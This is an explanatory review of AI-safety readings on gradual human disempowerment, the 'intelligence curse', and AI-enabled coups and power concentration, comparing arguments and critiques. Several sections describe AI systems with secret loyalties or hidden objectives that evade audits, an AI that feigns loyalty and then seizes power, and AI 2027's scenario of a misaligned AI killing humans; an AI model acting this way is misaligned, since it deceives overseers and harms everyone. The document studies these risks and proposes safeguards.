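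Disempowerment could be mild or severe. "Relative disempowerment" is the comfortable loss of influence described earlier, with people living on shares or government payments. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses can outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so some people can't afford necessities, even though entertainment costs almost nothing. Chin models the severe version as a short chain that starts with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to pay for basic needs. Most of the protection would then have to come late in the chain, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

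### Culture

The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and practices compete to spread. A recipe spreads because it is useful, while a destructive ideology may spread because it exploits people's weaknesses. But an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, which has limited how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even consume much of the world's content, an ideology could keep spreading even if it harmed the people who believed it. AI could also test new variants of an ideology much faster than societies learn to resist them.

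Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the hostile and emotional personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later AI models. People could then get models from other companies to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example is weaker than it looks because Sydney spread when humans found it funny or alarming. But it does show that some cultural patterns last partly because machines reproduce them easily.

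The paper compares the milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences, yet they have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture as a whole could end up in that position. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that people would no longer be able to correct the culture if it later became harmful.

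### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive, since a country that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats them badly risks a coup.

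AI could weaken each of these constraints. Tax revenue could come from AI profits, surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace much of the security force, and AI systems could draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. Elections might continue throughout, with politicians approving legislation they couldn't have written and can't really assess.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper and used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, has made this his main argument in public. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens built stronger economies and armies, so it may not last once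 AI does the work and the fighting.

Duvenaud also describes how people would lose their freedoms. Governments can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs to go to. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, and had AI to help them organise, a state that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse, so governments would restrict them. Governments would also have lost one of their main reasons for letting people move about freely, which is that people have to get to work.

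### How one loss leads to the next

The three systems influence one another in ways that can either correct problems or do damage. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to influence public policy and public attitudes. Similarly, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit persuading governments and voters to let them continue.

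Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments keep people out of poverty but make them dependent on a state that used to depend on them. If the government restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would help with that, but would also expose the government to whatever AI had done to the culture.

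"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that aligning each AI system with its user may not be enough. For example, a company's AI might cut the payroll because the board asked it to, while a lobbyist's AI argues against a tax on automation for a client. An AI in the education ministry might recommend closing a college that no longer pays for itself, and a companion app might keep its lonely user happy. Each system would be following its instructions, but none would have been told to preserve human influence over society as a whole.

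Much of the argument depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its operator wants can do all of these things, but one that acted on the considered interests of everybody affected might refuse, or at least warn people about the combined effect. Some of the disagreement over the argument arises because people use "aligned" in both senses.

### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on money. It began with an essay Rudolf Laine published in late December 2024 about how AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentives to care about humans. Drago then named the problem, and the two published a full series in April 2025. Duvenaud reviewed drafts, so the series isn't entirely independent of the gradual disempowerment paper.

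Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from such a resource rather than from taxing its people, so its rulers gain little by educating them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many governments and companies in a similar position. Companies would first freeze entry-level hiring, then lay off staff from the bottom of the organisation upwards, a process they call "pyramid replacement".

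Rentier states don't all treat their people badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut it only from 263 to 109. According to the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, part of the explanation is that rulers who face credible threats of revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine draw on this work and accept its explanation, but they think AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

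Norway did better still, with an oil fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic ones avoided this. That is encouraging for today's rich democracies, though none of these oil producers ever stopped needing workers. Unlike oil, AI could replace the people who run the industry and the ministry, and it won't run out. The analogy is therefore better support for the claim about incentives than for any prediction of how a democracy would respond. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, rejected the usual account of the resource curse.

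### A treasury that outgrows its workers

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a state called Merrow taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. AI then triples the size of Merrow's economy but takes over most of the work.

| Yearly figures for Merrow, in £ billion (invented) | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
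| Tax on capital income | 8 | 57 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

Merrow's training colleges cost £1 billion a year, and without them wages would be 10% lower. Before AI, the colleges add £6 billion to wages and £1.8 billion to tax revenue, so they more than pay for themselves. After AI, they add £1.5 billion to wages and only £0.45 billion to tax revenue. They are still worth having, because workers gain more than the colleges cost, but the treasury now loses money on them.

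Workers also have less bargaining power. Before AI, a month-long general strike stops nearly all production and costs the treasury about £2.2 billion, a twelfth of its annual revenue. After AI, machines keep producing during the strike, and the treasury loses less than £0.4 billion, under 1% of its annual revenue.

But Merrow has also become rich. Workers have lost £31.5 billion a year in take-home pay, while the treasury has gained £35.5 billion, so it could replace all their lost pay and have £4 billion left. People in this example need not become poor, but their income would come to depend on votes, laws and goodwill, because the government would have much less financial reason to support it.

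### AI and Leviathan

Courses often pair these texts with *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay series Samuel Hammond wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. "Leviathan" is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Hammond writes mainly about what happens if the state becomes too weak.

Hammond begins by imagining that everybody suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. The glasses would save some lives by revealing tumours early, but they would be a disaster for privacy and security. He thinks people debating AI safety focus too much on what AI does directly and neglect how institutions change in response, just as people who first debated internet safety discussed identity theft and missed the effects on politics.

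Hammond's explanation relies on transaction costs, the costs of finding people, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Governments do some jobs because private agreements would be too expensive to arrange and enforce. Cheaper monitoring can make government bigger. One study he cites found that the US federal bureaucracy grew in the 19th century as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials. But with AI, he expects the private sector to gain more than government, because it adopts technology faster and constitutional rights restrict it less. For example, the US government can't force suspects to incriminate themselves, but an employer might secretly run an AI lie detector on a recording of a worker's face.

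Hammond uses ride-sharing apps as a small-scale precedent. In New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and private platforms with their own ratings and rules took over much of the market from a public commission. He extends this to courts, schools, product safety and policing. In his timeline, agencies can't keep up by the early 2030s, and tax revenue falls as income moves from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs harder to audit. By the 2040s, cities are run as companies behind checkpoints, and militias roam outside. He presents this as informed speculation about what happens if the US government barely adapts.

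The story ends with engineers in a private city about to switch on a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. Hammond argues that earlier, less dramatic disruption could remove the institutions people would need to prevent an AI takeover.

### Where the three disagree

They disagree most sharply over whether the state gets stronger or weaker. Drago and Laine expect governments to collect large sums from AI, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that can stop unrest before it starts. Hammond expects the US government to be unable to collect its taxes. In Merrow, the answer depends on how much of the tax on capital the treasury collects. If clever accounting cut the effective rate from 20% to below about 7.5%, Merrow would have less revenue than it had before AI, even though its economy would be three times the size.

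Hammond later wrote about both dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which describes free societies as living in a "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. AI could push a society out of this corridor into either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups with powerful AI. The direction could differ between countries.

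The texts also differ on who ends up with the power. In Drago and Laine's account, it goes mostly to the humans who control AI companies, states and scarce resources, at least for a while. In Hammond's story, it goes to private organisations. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could end up with none of it.

These differences matter for policy. Hammond wants governments to adopt AI quickly in their own work, because otherwise they will lose their functions to private companies. Kulveit and colleagues list the same pressure to adopt AI among the ways citizens lose influence over their governments. Drago and Laine put more weight on strong democratic institutions and on keeping people economically useful, to prevent the bad incentives from arising. A government could perhaps follow all of this advice by using AI while keeping people in important roles, but it would be slower than a government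 that replaced them.

### Would property and voting keep people in control?

Davidson (2025) gives the most detailed criticism of the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why, if human wages disappear, the income wouldn't go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems don't earn wages by default. If they did, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners could have AI invest their money for them. Davidson agrees that most people own little and could lose their influence, but he counts that as power concentration.

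Duvenaud replies to Wiblin that owners have lost control of economies before. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings once held enormous power and are now figureheads. Property rights also depend on a state that will enforce them, and people who can't work have no way to recover if the state stops.

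These precedents give the argument only limited support. The aristocrats lost their position to other humans, and the kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. Duvenaud says he has no conclusive story for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small share of the economy's income for ever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his case. The argument is therefore stronger when applied to people with few assets than to humanity as a whole.

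Voters might protect people who own nothing by taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, and Merrow could afford to. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise protection from automation and then find that competition with other countries stops them from providing it. He also thinks that people living on a fixed amount of government money would come to see one another as rivals, because whatever one group gets leaves less for the rest. He concedes that they could instead campaign together for more money. His point about competition also applies better to bans than to taxes. A country that stopped its firms from using AI would quickly fall behind, but one that taxed their profits could still have a fully automated economy.

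### Would people see it coming?

People about to lose everything would normally try to prevent it. Davidson points out that a few dozen people may run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If researchers have solved alignment, these leaders will have truthful AI advisers, far more capable than any human, to warn them and help them negotiate. The leaders will also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that a world where alignment works but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

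Even if a warning convinced leaders that a race is dangerous, they could still fail to agree on who should give up what and how to share the gains from stopping. Some might knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a lifetime and leaves the future to their AI. It also matters whom the advisers serve. A ministry's AI would probably work for the ministry as an institution, and a minister who tried to redirect it towards personal goals would rightly meet resistance.

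Davidson built his own, more convincing version of the argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of others adapting their systems for particular markets. People get ahead by giving their AI systems more freedom, even when the systems use some of it for worthless ends. They then adopt beliefs that justify this and choose AI products that play down the long-term harm. Truthful AI is available, but most people don't want it, and those who want it hold a shrinking share of the resources. The AI systems are slightly misaligned, but none seeks power.

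There is a little evidence about how AI affects its users' judgement. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The study found patterns in which the AI undermined users' autonomy, and signs that the potential for this was increasing. Its authors included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, a lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper. The findings give some reason to doubt that AI advice will always make people more independent. But individual conversations are very different from the loss of control over an economy, and the study doesn't show whether one leads to the other.

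A different criticism is that the argument treats people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, says that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects fear of AI to produce protest movements, political conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before the technology arrives. He finds a similar gap in a formal model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans and limited resources are the only obstacle.

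Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whoever resists will lose ground to whoever doesn't, and Duvenaud's version includes mass protests and a government crackdown. But neither explains why the crackdown should succeed if resistance begins early, while governments still need human police and taxpayers. The criticism makes the outcome look less certain, though it doesn't show which side would win.

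### Does the argument need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson doesn't consider gradual disempowerment a separate major risk. He thinks the convincing versions either involve misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. His own version requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time without seeking power. He doubts this would happen, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at great speed and would probably either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that it was hard to worry about jobs when an AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous.

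Duvenaud accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that the most likely future is one in which people go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then either fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover. The gradual process would still matter in that case, because a society that had handed over its economy and army would find it hard to resist. He puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. This estimate is based on judgement rather than a model, and it covers other routes to disaster besides gradual disempowerment.

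### Would it be bad, or only strange?

A world where AI makes most decisions would be unfamiliar but not necessarily worse. Davidson compares humans who insist on making the big decisions to a ten-year-old who wants to make them. People are often selfish and incompetent, and if AI were well aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Research since the 1950s has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields, and Collins, who became interested in gradual disempowerment while taking BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course, has long argued for handing more decisions to machines. But he worries about where this would end if competition removed people from decisions entirely.

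A related philosophical objection is that AI systems might one day have experiences and interests of their own, so a future that belonged to them might be valuable even if humans had little part in it. Duvenaud answers that people should keep control for now so that they can decide this later. They could still give most of the universe to other minds if they concluded on reflection that they wanted to. Competition, though, would probably favour whatever grows fastest, which might be something nobody values. He told Wiblin that the default result of such pressures is beings like locusts that grow for the sake of growing.

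He also describes a future in which people live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and a family's acre could support millions of digital minds instead. The family looks selfish for keeping the land, and by then it has no power to keep it. This is a good reason to care about control as well as comfort. But the scenario assumes that the earlier society made no lasting provision for people, and Duvenaud agrees that such provision might be very cheap.

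### Can anyone do much about it now?

Even if the danger is real, it may be better to work on something else first. Davidson argues that by the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment would give them years to study the problem as it developed, with help from better AI.

Waiting makes sense only if people will still be able to act later, and the argument is that they might not. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, coordination and government in place before decision-makers conclude that human opinions aren't worth listening to. But he told Wiblin that this work is far harder to make progress on than ordinary alignment research. It is also less neglected in one sense, since hardly anyone opposes better institutions. He thinks people do neglect designing institutions with AI as a tool and with stakes this high in mind, though.

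Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. They acknowledge that companies have a strong reason to evade rules that cost them a lot of profit, and that a country that adopts such rules alone may lose ground to others. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. One LessWrong reader wanted more concrete scenarios and factual claims, which would make it easier to tell whether a particular remedy would help.

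Measuring the problem is easier. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue, which governments already publish. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If a typical rich country began to get that much of its revenue from AI companies, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse had begun.

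## How could AI let a small group seize power?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it, but a coup needs at least one person who wants power. Until now, a coup has also needed other people to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for help, even in established democracies. Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate major risk.

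### Why a coup needs other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which is also a key point in the gradual disempowerment argument. These people can refuse to cooperate. According to Forethought, people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

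A coup can succeed with few active plotters. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can win if the rest of the army doesn't step in. Other units may stay out because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup is popular, or realize too late what is happening.

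Each additional person in a plot is also someone who might report it. Suppose a general needs 15 officers, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the plan. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Real officers don't decide independently, since one who thinks the coup has already won may keep quiet. But a general who could give the same orders to machines wouldn't have to worry about officers reporting the plan.

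Forethought describes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. By 2030, an AI company might be able to afford to run millions or even billions of copies around the clock.

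### Soldiers and officials who obey one person

One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the people who run an institution. Heads of state, senior officers or the chief executive of an AI company could use one. They might ask for one without planning a coup, because obedient staff are also useful for ordinary purposes.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers because of growing tension with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't make clear which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

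A ruler with such a workforce would also be hard to remove. Strikes would do little damage, as in Merrow, and the ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law. It also wants governments to divide control of military AI so that nobody commands enough machines to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so the general would again need those 15 officers. Alternatively, a government could require several people to approve any order for large groups of machines to act together, and perhaps let a court veto it. More tentatively, the report suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection.

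It is hard to specify how an AI should obey the law in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a parliament may both claim the law is on their side. If the AI follows the intent of whoever wrote its rules, those people have a power that nobody else can inspect. If it defers to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. Courts run by humans pose less of a problem today because people would ignore a court that suddenly claimed to run the government. Forethought has no firm answer, and recommends testing the systems in advance on a very large number of unusual cases. This is the least finished part of the proposal, and a good reason to divide control as well as write better rules.

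### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system might also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are best placed to arrange this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might try. The secrecy keeps people from objecting, as they could if the loyalty were open. For example, a parliament can't debate whether robots should answer to the president if it doesn't know that they already do.

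The danger would grow once AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. A hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems an army buys. Inspectors who examined only the finished systems would be checking them long after the loyalty was introduced.

Researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Nobody knows whether that will remain true. Hadshar sees some reasons for optimism, since testers can observe a system in many situations and suspicious training data may be easy to spot. But she isn't confident that hidden objectives would be caught, because a company might not give auditors enough access, or might be so far ahead that outsiders lacked the tools to check its work.

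The main safeguard Forethought proposes is an audit by independent experts who can examine an AI system's inner workings and training data. It also recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development, and that security rules bind even the most senior executives. It advises armies to use AI from several developers, so that no single company's systems could carry out a coup. This would offer some protection even if the auditors missed something.

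### Capabilities that only a few people can use

AI systems loyal to a small group are most dangerous once governments and armies depend on them. But an executive or senior official might be able to seize power before then if they alone could use the strongest AI.

Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink because training costs are rising and a company whose AI improved itself might leave its competitors behind. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

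Access could narrow within each company too. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. They will probably restrict dangerous capabilities further, for good safety reasons, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. And if AI does the research, the company won't need many human researchers who know what its best system can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of AI, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it for their own ends. Governments have little oversight of such systems, so the group could work quickly and in secret.

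The group might hack an army's autonomous weapons, or build its own force in automated factories where no human worker could raise the alarm. AI could also help with more familiar ways of taking power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president uses superhuman campaign advice to win landslide victories, takes selected opponents to court, and eventually dissolves the legislature. In another, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. Plotters take control of the adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Nobody resists, so the plotters don't need to replace human soldiers with machines.

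To prevent this, Forethought would share capabilities with more people, but share the more dangerous ones less widely. It would make strategic advice public where possible, give hacking capabilities first to people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise weapons research. Forethought strongly advises against leaving any dangerous capability with a single actor, even though sharing it increases the risk that a terrorist or a hostile state will get it.

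A leader who wanted to seize power might try to scrap all these safeguards. Forethought replies that some of them, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, can't be changed by one side alone. Many people might also seize power only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. As long as nobody knows who will get that opportunity, even powerful people have a reason to agree on limits. Anyone who pulls clearly ahead loses that reason, so the agreement would have to come early.

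### How power could concentrate without a coup

Courses list a reading called "Extreme Power Concentration", which is almost certainly Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article of the same title. She wrote the article mainly for people new to the subject, according to her announcement, *New 80k problem profile*. Hadshar first published it in April 2025 and updated it in December. An earlier version had a narrower title, *AI-enabled power grabs*.

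The longer article covers much more than coups. 80,000 Hours uses "extreme power concentration" to mean that a small number of people can make all the important decisions about the future. Overthrowing one government wouldn't give a group that much power, since even the most powerful government doesn't make all those decisions today. Hadshar describes three dynamics that could together produce such concentration: deliberate power grabs, growing economic inequality, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening.

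The power grabs include the coups described above. The economic part begins with the same loss of bargaining power as gradual disempowerment, but Hadshar is concerned with the few people who gain from it. Today a billionaire who wants to get a lot done has to find, persuade and organise workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough computing power, the billionaire could run more copies of an AI instead, which would make it much easier to turn money into power and power into more money.

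A country or company might even become richer than the rest of the world combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one if growth kept accelerating. In the invented example below, two economies follow the same path, but one starts a year earlier. Output begins at 100 and takes four years to double, then two years, then one, and so on.

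| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 168 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 400 | 283 | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 2 times |
| 7.5 | 1,600 | 566 | 2.8 times |
| 7.75 | 3,200 | 673 | 4.8 times |

If output had kept doubling every four years, the leader would have stayed 19% ahead forever. Real growth can't accelerate like this for long, and followers can usually copy the leader. Hadshar thinks that to outgrow the world, a country would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country now has more than about a quarter of world output, so this is one of the more speculative parts of her argument.

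Her third dynamic, which she calls epistemic interference, is the one researchers have studied least. Events may move so fast that people need AI to follow them, and the AI may favour the company that built it, whether or not anybody intended that. Powerful people could also hide what they are doing or run lobbying campaigns tailored to individual politicians. Interviewing her for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Qureshi asked why people wouldn't just distrust information from an AI. Hadshar agreed that very obvious bias might put people off, but she worried about subtler bias. She was also less concerned about the general public than about journalists and judges, who have a more direct role in limiting power.

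The article's main scenario shows how the three could combine. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it brings all American AI development under one council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power for American AI, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the plan fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which run on models from the two merging companies, and hear that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives have no need to seize control openly, although they could.

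Elections could continue in such a world. Hadshar told Qureshi that she didn't expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines that biased AI systems help parties choose candidates who approve of what the technology companies are doing, and that whoever promises the most generous payments wins. In her scenario, voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment.

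80,000 Hours warns that people who seize power may be cruel or selfish, and cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. It argues that even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to keep looking after everyone else, and might impose their own values forever, without the disagreement that has helped people notice moral mistakes.

However, Hadshar recommends that most readers bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or make rivals try to seize power first. She knew of only a few dozen people working on it at all.

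### What AI 2027 says about human power

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists a video summary of it beside the coups report under "Power concentration". MIT's *Week 4* uses the same video to connect many risks.

The AI 2027 scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI waits until it has enough robots, then kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build AI that people can monitor more reliably. The resulting superintelligence is aligned, but to a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials, who now have power over humanity's fate.

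The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario's race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome. They don't recommend either ending. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the slowdown was a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

Both endings start from roughly the same situation, in which one company has AI far ahead of everybody else's. Whether alignment is solved determines whether humans or machines end up in charge, but not how many humans. A LessWrong post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, makes this explicit by assuming that AI reliably does what its operators want and examining what they could do with it. The scenario is therefore a reasonable choice for a lesson on power concentration, although someone who remembers only the bioweapon will have learned about AI takeover instead.

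The two dangers can also occur one after the other. Forethought points out that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup could succeed at first, but the AI could then seize power for itself. Better audits would help against both dangers, since auditors look for hidden aims whether or not a person put them there. Other remedies conflict. For example, merging the leading projects, as in the slowdown ending, could reduce racing but make a coup easier.

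In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This proposal is quite different from either of the scenario's endings.

### Institutions and self-interest

Extreme power concentration would harm most people, as well as many who are powerful today. They can defend themselves through courts, elections, newspapers and police. These have worked well against coups in mature democracies, so it would be surprising if they all failed at once.

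Hadshar accepted in her interview with Qureshi that this was a serious objection. She replied that these institutions developed over centuries to work at human speed, while an AI company might change within months. War or unemployment could distract people, and it might be hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change in who holds power. Some elites who could resist might also become so rich from their investments that they wouldn't want to.

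The risk of a military coup using AI depends a good deal on whether governments automate their armies, which they haven't yet decided. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them work only if the army has already deployed autonomous weapons on a large scale. A country that kept human soldiers in most of its units would block those three, or at least make them much harder, but it might feel unable to keep them there if its enemies automated first. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, cited by 80,000 Hours, gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, though one such system is still a long way from an automated army.

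### Rival developers

A company can't easily overpower a country if its competitors have AI that is nearly as good. Those competitors could help the government defend itself, inspect one another's systems, and sell similar capabilities to everyone else. The original AI 2027 scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months. At the start of 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for first place, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) put two rivals only one month behind.

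Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but argues that competition between companies doesn't stop power from concentrating inside them. A president who controlled an automated army would not need a lead in AI to seize power. A short lead could also matter more once AI did the research, because a fast system might do a month of human thinking in a day.

If the leader in the invented economies had a one-month lead instead of a year's, it would be 1.5% ahead at first and 26% ahead by the last row of the table. That advantage is real but not obviously decisive against two competitors and a government. The objection therefore seems to be a fairly strong reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup, provided that the gap stays small and the rivals don't join forces. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a head of state could.

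### Holding on to power

Seizing power is often easier than keeping it. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both fell, and a group that took over one country would still face every other country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't by itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail.

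80,000 Hours and Jones both argue that AI could keep a dictatorship going after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would not threaten a fully automated state, and that if one country dominated the world, no foreign enemy could bring down its government.

This explains why a regime might last once it controlled nearly everything, but it is less convincing about the period before that, when the new rulers would still depend on foreign suppliers, human engineers and perhaps AI systems they didn't fully trust. They could also fall out with one another, as small ruling groups often do. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress might let the leading country, currently the United States, dominate all the others, and that a successful coup there could then give the plotters control of the world. The claim that a coup would be permanent therefore assumes a much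 larger technological lead than the claim that one could happen.

### Slower progress

Nearly all of this depends on AI becoming much more capable, and some of it depends on that happening very quickly. If AI research proves hard to speed up, competitors will have time to catch up and governments to write rules. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she wouldn't have been very worried about extreme power concentration, only about more moderate kinds.

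Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

A fast jump in AI capabilities matters most for coups that rely on exclusive access, since it could leave one company far ahead of the rest. Coups that rely on openly loyal AI don't need such a jump. An army could replace its soldiers over 20 years, buying from several ordinary suppliers, and still end up with machines that put the president's orders above the law. Slow progress would give parliaments more time to forbid this, but they would have to act before the president had the machines.

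## When and why did courses add the new topics?

The main texts on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups came out within about four months, from Laine's essay in late December 2024 to the coups report in April 2025 (the date given in Forethought's *Our research*). BlueDot redesigned its courses in 2025. By spring 2026, the coups report was a core reading in three of them, while gradual disempowerment was core in one and a choice in another. At MIT and Harvard, both topics appeared mainly in the extra readings or in a list of risks.

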